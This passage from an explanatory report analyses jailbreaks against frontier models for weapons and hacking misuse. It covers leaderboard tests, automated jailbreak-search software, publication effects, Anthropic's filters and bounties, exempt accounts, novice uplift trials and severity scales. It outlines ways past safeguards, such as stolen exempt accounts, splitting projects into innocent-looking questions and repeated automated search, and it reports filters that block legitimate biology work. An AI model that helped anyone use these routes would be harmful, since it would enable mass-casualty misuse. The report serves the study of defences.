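The figures come from tests described in the technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced tester put together another 500. The researchers first tried each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Attacks that worked on at least half of the requests in a field went on to 24 new requests,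 and those that passed again went on to a full set of 72. An attack that worked on at least 75% of the full set counted as universal in that field.

The cost estimate multiplies the price of a query by the number of attacks someone would have to try and the number of queries needed to test each one. Testing is a large part of the expense because an attack that works once may not work reliably. The estimate includes about 100 queries to confirm a promising attack. A seller who has already done this testing saves the customer money, if the customer can trust the results.

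These figures include only the fees for using the model, not the work of building the toolkit or replacing banned accounts.

The $58 jailbreak may also be less broad than it seems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says it drew harmful information from every field tested. But the technical report counted a jailbreak if it was universal in at least one field, and the random search found none that was universal in biology on either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

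Grading errors may explain part of the result for biology. Timm and colleagues compared their automatic grader with human judgements and found that it missed a third of the real successes in that field. If it always missed that many, an attack that worked every time would score about 67% on average, below the threshold. But the grader passed ten of the expert's biology attacks on the previous model, Grok 4.3, and none on Grok 4.5, so the safeguards probably improved as well.

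Expertise made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 385 of the expert's 500 attacks were universal in at least one field, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers were 231 and 18. The expert's success rate was about 12 times that of random search on Grok and 26 times on Gemini. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in three or more fields. Both sets did best against the same models in the same fields, so the expert seems to have exploited known weaknesses more quickly without finding new kinds.

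The UK AI Security Institute measures the effort of finding a jailbreak in experts' time. For biological misuse, stronger safeguards raised that time from 10 minutes on one model to more than seven hours on another. But the attacks on the two models performed similarly once found, according to the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the formula, F rose a great deal, but anyone who received a copy of the jailbreak would have avoided the increase.

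The effort can vary just as much within one model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk about the institute's tests, Davies reports that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Someone planning a biological attack could therefore need much longer to break the same chatbot than a seller of phishing tools would.

The institute's latest figure is for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that in 2026 the institute's testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, including tasks in which the model acts over several steps. At an invented rate of $200 an hour, the jailbreak would cost $1,200 to find, or $1.20 per use over a thousand uses. OpenAI later updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't confirm how well the final version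 worked.

FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI's updates may account for the difference. FAR.AI did not test attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which are often more powerful but take more work. A model can therefore resist a large collection of ready-made attacks and still be vulnerable to a specialist who spends a day on it. The ready-made collection is the more relevant test of what a beginner could do without a specialist's help.

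None of these measurements shows that the answers were correct or that a beginner could use them.

### Publicity

When someone publishes a jailbreak, readers can use it without having to find it themselves, but the developer also learns what to fix. As a made-up example, suppose someone keeps a jailbreak private and uses it 20 times a day for 100 days, or 2,000 times in all. If they publish it instead, strangers might use it 1,000 times a day for four days before the developer fixes it. Total use roughly doubles, to 4,080, while the finder's own use drops from 2,000 to 80. With a faster fix, publication could easily reduce total use.

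Keeping the text hidden solves only part of this problem for a seller, because every new customer sends more messages through the developer's systems.

Obscurity may help a jailbreak survive. After the November 2023 update, the best prompt from the large sharing communities worked 48% of the time, while three from smaller communities still worked more than 80% of the time. But Shen and colleagues tested 129 prompts from the smaller communities, so a few may have survived by chance.

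Disclosure had a quick effect in June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way to get Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government placed export controls on the model on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. By 30 June, the company says, it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but the filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

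Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The case shows how fast a developer can act under government pressure, but it probably isn't typical, given the poor reporting channels that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe.

When a jailbreak prompt becomes well known, developers may block its text without fixing the weakness behind it. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of well-known prompts to do badly because developers block them, so they adapted the underlying ideas instead. This broke two of the four models.

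### Selling the search

Instead of a single prompt, a seller might offer software that searches for new jailbreaks. When the developer blocked a prompt, the customer would run the search again. The software could outlast any single jailbreak as long as the developer blocked only particular prompts without fixing the weakness they exploit.

Automated searches for jailbreaks have worked for years. Yu and colleagues built a prototype in which a language model repeatedly revised prompts that had failed. It turned 729 of 766 prompts (95%) into working jailbreaks, although the targets were again models from 2023. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute's team used its own algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated questions and prompts until it complied.

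In an invented example, finding each jailbreak by hand costs $10,000, while software that searches for them costs $50,000 to develop and $300 in fees per search. Once the AI developer has fixed five jailbreaks, the two approaches have cost about the same. After ten fixes, the manual approach has cost $100,000 and the software $53,000. If the AI developer issued a fix every week, the software would start saving the seller money in less than two months.

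FAR.AI's results suggest that a search procedure can keep working after the target model changes. The move from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 eliminated the universal jailbreaks in biology, but the same toolkit found at least as many as before in each of the other four fields. The toolkit's building blocks allow more than 100 million valid combinations, so blocking them one at a time would be impractical.

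The software would also supply some of the skill that jailbreaking requires, much as exploit kits supplied the skill needed to attack browsers. It might not supply all of it, since random search did far worse than the expert did with the same building blocks.

Automated searches for jailbreaks are easy to notice because most of the messages fail and many look alike, so a customer might lose several accounts before finding a jailbreak that works. Model developers can also run their own searches. OpenAI trains its models against automated attackers and retests new models with jailbreaks from earlier rounds. A developer that obtained a copy of the criminals' search software could train and test its models against the output in the same way, and might then block a whole family of jailbreaks at once. The seller would then have to improve the software, which is harder than running it again.

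## Why defences against catastrophic misuse focus on novices and universal jailbreaks

Reusable jailbreaks worry AI companies most in chemistry and biology, where one successful attacker could kill a great many people. The companies design their strictest safeguards mainly to stop people with little training, who would need a model's help many times.

### The attacker that companies have in mind

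Anthropic applies stronger safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to models that may be able to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of that training. Claude Opus 4 was the first model to get these safeguards, in May 2025. Anthropic hadn't established that the model needed them, but it couldn't rule out that it did.

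OpenAI draws a similar line. Its Preparedness Framework is the policy that determines when its models need extra safeguards. Under the April 2025 version, a model has "High" capability in this field if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice here means anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant subject.

Defences focus on universal jailbreaks because making such weapons is hard. Experts told Anthropic that it takes a great deal of knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently includes steps that can hold up the whole project. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) therefore assumes that a non-expert would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. A jailbreak that works only occasionally would be of little use, as the 30-question example showed. The safeguards aren't meant to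 stop someone from learning a single widely available fact, such as the formula of a nerve agent, although they often do.

Novices also matter because there are so many of them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 experts and 10 million novices with basic training can use a model, and that one in a million in each group wants to commit mass murder. That gives an expected 0.001 would-be attackers among the experts and 10 among the novices. If the model raised the experts' chance of success from 50% to 100%, it would add 0.0005 expected attacks. If it raised the novices' chance from 0.01% to 1%, it would add about 0.1, roughly 200 times as many. The result depends heavily on assuming that murderous intent is equally common in both groups, and Anthropic says nobody can yet base estimates of this risk on solid statistics.

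Anthropic's February 2026 risk report assumes the same kind of attacker but concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, because radiological and nuclear weapons depend more on obtaining materials and knowledge from a model would speed up their development less. Anthropic gives priority to biological agents that could cause a pandemic, because a chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to do comparable damage, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. It rates the overall risk from its models in this area as very low but not negligible.

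### Filters and what they cost

Anthropic's main defence is a pair of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. In the first large test, 405 invited participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that increased refusals by only 0.38% and did about as well in automated tests, though these are less demanding than thousands of hours of attacks by people.

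Anthropic later held a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants who got past the filters on the first question, only four answered all eight. Each needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even after answering seven questions, they needed at least three more hours for the last one, so their methods were far from ready-made products. They also got feedback on the quality of each answer from an automated grader, which a criminal wouldn't have, and they needed at least 40 rounds of it on the sixth question.

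The answers participants extracted were often incomplete. Successful jailbreaks scored an average of 4.8 points for useful detail across the eight questions, compared with 7.0 for a model without safeguards. The gap probably overstates how much jailbreaking degrades a model's answers, because participants moved on as soon as they had passed a question. On one of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher.

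Anthropic has since developed a second generation of these filters, but still says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Claude Fable 5 had the company's strongest safeguards so far when it came out in June 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), outsiders who were offered rewards spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break it and found no universal jailbreak. When a filter flags a request, a less capable model answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, counting both dangerous and harmless requests.

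The restrictions mostly affected people with questions about biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, so that everyone else could use it while researchers refined the filter. An update in August cut the biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Students and patients could then get help with ordinary questions, but Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

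### Bounties and quick repairs

Since no filter is perfect, Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks before attackers do. Rewards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000 in 2025, and the maximum had risen to $45,000 by February 2026. Participants try to get eight harmful biology questions past the filters. Partial successes earn something, but the payments rise steeply, which encourages participants to look for a universal method. On average, more than 100 people took part each month. OpenAI has a bounty programme for the same kinds of weapons, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say these two companies are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak.

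Filters that withstand bounty hunters may still be less secure than they appear, however. Anthropic built an automated attacker and compared it with everyone who had entered its biology bounties between April and September 2026. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the people had weeks or months. Anthropic can use the results to improve its filters, but a skilled attacker with a similar system could do much better than the bounty results suggest.

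Once Anthropic knows about a jailbreak, it can have a language model write many variations and train the filter on them. In an experiment with about 16,000 recorded attack prompts, training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took one or two hours, although deploying it could take days. The new filter also wrongly blocked 21.5% of the questions on a test of difficult but harmless biology, up from 17.9%.

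In 2025, Anthropic expected that an effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on at most 10–20% of days. As of February 2026, it knew of none that had been publicly available since the new filters launched in May 2025. Fixing the jailbreaks that bounty hunters and other testers reported privately had taken longer than it had hoped.

Even at the rate Anthropic expected, a novice with an eight-week project would have had access on about 6 to 11 days. That could be enough for someone who saved up questions, but it would be less useful to someone whose experiment had just failed and who needed to know why. Anthropic admits it doesn't know whether a novice could get a detailed plan in one session and then carry it out without the model. If a novice could, short-lived jailbreaks would be more dangerous than Anthropic assumes.

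Safeguards can also fail without a jailbreak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biology filters didn't cover its contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, but the error lasted far longer than Anthropic expected any public jailbreak to.

### Exceptions for people the company trusts

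Strict filters are easier to justify if researchers with a good reason can be exempted from them. By February 2026, Anthropic had approved up to 10,000 exemptions for one large life sciences company and a few hundred for other users. US government staff with security clearances could use a version without the filters on isolated networks. Since November 2025, employees of large organisations have had to qualify individually instead of being covered by an organisation-wide exemption.

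Anthropic extends this idea to a whole product line with its Fable and Mythos models, which differ only in their safeguards. Approved organisations can use Mythos with fewer restrictions. A verification programme also gives life scientists more permissive access to Mythos and other models.

Attackers have a reason to steal any account that is exempt from the filters. With a stolen account, they would still face the model's refusal training but not the filters. Anthropic relies on vetting, monitoring and searches for leaked keys to prevent this, and calls such an attack unlikely, though not implausible. It expects to grant more exemptions over time, which will give attackers more accounts to target.

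### Whether AI helps novices with biology

Anthropic has tested how much its models help people plan a biological attack. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a weapon, and specialists graded the results. People who could use only the internet scored 25% on average. Participants averaged 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Claude Opus 4, both with their safeguards removed. All the participants who used Opus 4 still made critical errors, so the higher scores don't mean that any plan would have worked.

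A smaller trial comes close to testing what a buyer would get from a jailbreak seller. In it, 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology spent up to 16 hours planning how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, and eight had a model without safeguards. The other eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them, much as a wrapper service does for its customers.

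The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the internet group, even though technical problems led to it getting an extra day. The jailbreak made the model answer, but the answers don't seem to have been good enough to help. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Anthropic also warns that other jailbreaks may not reduce the quality of answers as much.

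Nobody in these trials had to make anything, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical work. Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety filters. The participants received safety training but no instructions, and had to work out for themselves which materials to use.

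The study mainly measured how many people completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help more with individual steps. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, the share of people who got that far was also larger in the AI group. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

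The models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials, and the researchers suspect that novices couldn't recognise the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone. People who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells.

The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory. On the other hand, the models are now well over a year old, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work.

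AI has looked far more useful to novices when they work only on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, AI made novices about four times as accurate. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks, usually one each. The samples are small, but together with the laboratory trial, the results suggest that models are much better at giving novices knowledge than manual skill.

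If so, a universal jailbreak in 2025 would have removed only one of a novice's difficulties. The best models have improved a great deal since. Anthropic says its assessments indicate that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere. It hasn't published a laboratory trial with that model, so it's still unclear how far the improvement carries over to practical work.

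### Whether anyone sells this kind of help

Anthropic hires outside companies to search forums and black markets for jailbreaks that could help with chemical or biological weapons. By February 2026 the companies had found no universal jailbreak in private spaces, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether none existed or the companies had failed to get into the right places. The market studies discussed earlier found chatbots for hacking, fraud and sexual images, but the researchers were studying cybercrime and had little reason to look for advice on weapons.

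Some people do try to get such help from models directly. Anthropic (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026) quotes the company as saying that people had used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". That wording could describe research with several possible purposes, and it doesn't suggest that anyone had bought a jailbreak.

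The profit motive that spread exploit kits is mostly missing from catastrophic misuse. Kit buyers could cover the rental fees with what they earned from infected computers, whereas a mass-casualty attack brings in nothing. Someone selling tools for such attacks would have few customers and little repeat business, and would attract far more police attention than someone selling phishing tools. Even Xanthorox's developer threatened to ban customers who made phishing sites.

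A person who finds a good biology jailbreak can also sell it legally. Anthropic's maximum bounty of $45,000 is more than all the payments that researchers traced to WormGPT. The comparison is rough because WormGPT may have received other payments. A seller could also try to sell the jailbreak to criminals first and then claim the bounty.

Help with weapons might still spread as a by-product of ordinary cybercrime. The seller of an unrestricted chatbot doesn't have to intend it for terrorists, and leaving the dangerous topics in takes no extra work. FAR.AI found that some jailbreaks work in several fields, but safeguards for biology are often stronger than others. A jailbreak made for phishing may well fail against them, and the seller would lose hardly any customers by not fixing it. Anthropic similarly says that its own filters block so few activities that not many people have a reason to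 break them.

A rich group could also commission a jailbreak privately, which would resemble an exploit broker's business more than the trade in kits. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the seller and every buyer would have to keep the method secret, bounty hunters would have to fail to find it first, and the purchase might expose the attacker.

Buying is only one of the ways that a novice could get past the safeguards, and perhaps not the easiest:

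| Route | What the novice would gain | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a jailbreak | An expert's method | Scams, fixes and the risk of exposure |
| Using a published jailbreak | The same, at no cost | The developer can see it and fix it |
| Stealing an exempt account | Access without the filters | Monitoring and cancelled keys |
| Finding a skilled accomplice | Judgement and practical skill | Few would agree, and any of them might inform the police |
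| Running an open-weight model | Lasting access without filters | Weaker models and the cost of hardware |

Anthropic considers a published jailbreak the most likely route, and the history of jailbreaks supports this. Hobbyists gave away nearly all the prompts that Lin and colleagues collected in 2023, so the prompts could spread without a profit motive.

An accomplice would be more valuable than any jailbreak because they could provide the practical skill that participants in the laboratory trial lacked. But they would be much harder to obtain, because strangers can't easily specify or check this kind of help.

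Open-weight models are the biggest problem for a defence built around filters. They are estimated to trail the best closed models in hacking by 5 to 13 months. If the lag in biology is the same, some would have caught up with Claude Opus 4 between October 2025 and June 2026. The gap in biology may be wider, because developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Even so, filters on an older hosted model protect very little once an open model can do the same things. A novice can also try hosted models with weaker safeguards, and Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists could "shop around" in this way.

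### Experts, innocent questions and rare events

One objection to the focus on novices is that the most dangerous people don't need a universal jailbreak. An expert can tell a good answer from a bad one and may need help with only a few steps, so a narrow jailbreak could be enough, or they might not need one at all.

The usual argument for focusing on novices, that experts are few and have less to gain from a model, is less convincing now than it was in 2025. Anthropic says Fable 5 can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and it cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such programmes could use a model to speed up work they can already do.

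Anthropic sets a separate threshold for the risk of new kinds of weapons, which well-supported expert teams might develop. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that this threshold now concerns whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. He thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other ways a model could help, such as making existing experts much faster without replacing them.

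Attackers could also divide a harmful project into questions that look innocent. Anthropic says it designs its filters to limit this tactic, but neither its 2025 report nor its February 2026 report gives test results to support the claim. Even without the filters, novices would probably struggle, because they would have to know which questions to ask and how the answers fit together, which is much of the expertise they lack. Experts could do it more easily, and Anthropic acknowledges that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

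Filters can counter this only by blocking a lot of legitimate biology. Fable 5 still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, even when the user is developing a medicine. A verification programme reduces this problem for scientists who qualify, though researchers at small or little-known institutions may find it harder to prove that they do.

The lack of a visible market is also weak evidence of safety, because a single customer could be enough for a catastrophe. Market studies are good at measuring trades with thousands of buyers, such as the one in booters, but they can easily miss one private sale. Years without an attack don't prove much either. If the chance of an attack were 26% a year, ten years would still pass without one about one time in 20.

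The same lack of data makes it hard to show that the safeguards' benefits outweigh their drawbacks. Terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons, but rarely and with limited casualties, and Anthropic says that AI's contribution to the danger is not yet empirically established. It argues for acting anyway because an engineered or released pathogen could cause damage on the scale of COVID-19, so even a small increase in the risk would matter. Trials with novices are more informative here than market counts, because researchers can measure what people achieve without waiting for an attack.

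### Ranking jailbreaks by severity

Companies that can't prevent every jailbreak have to decide which ones to fix first. They have no agreed standard for doing so, although ordinary software has had a common system for scoring vulnerabilities for years. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe developers disputing how serious a reported jailbreak is and deciding on their own when to update their safeguards.

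In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three groups by what they unlock. The company sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

The company's draft scale for hacking, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, is more detailed. It runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of use and availability set the initial level, which assessors can raise but not lower.

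Ease of use and availability are the parts of the scale that matter most for novices. Anthropic gives a jailbreak a higher score if the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill with language models. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try therefore scores higher than one that takes skilled prompting and many retries. A jailbreak gets full marks for availability once it is public and none if a trusted tester keeps it confidential, so publishing it can raise its level even if the method stays the same.

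A jailbreak is level 0 on the scale if it gives attackers no capability beyond their existing tools, however broad, easy or well known it is. This makes sense for hacking, where beginners can already download working attack scripts. The scale also treats faster work by experts as a greater gain than help that only novices could use. In biology, the main concern has been almost the reverse, because a jailbreak that taught specialists nothing could still be extremely serious if it gave many untrained people a specialist's knowledge. A scale for biology would need to measure the gain for experts and novices separately.

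FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard instead of a ranking. A model fails if any known or easily found jailbreak from a published set of techniques can reliably get practical help with hacking or mass-casualty weapons. Timm and colleagues chose techniques that other companies already defend against, so a developer whose model fails can't claim the problem is unsolved. A model that passes may still be vulnerable, because the first version leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

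Safety reports already use severity levels. Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Critical is the highest level on its draft scale, so the statement would be true even if testers had found jailbreaks one level below.
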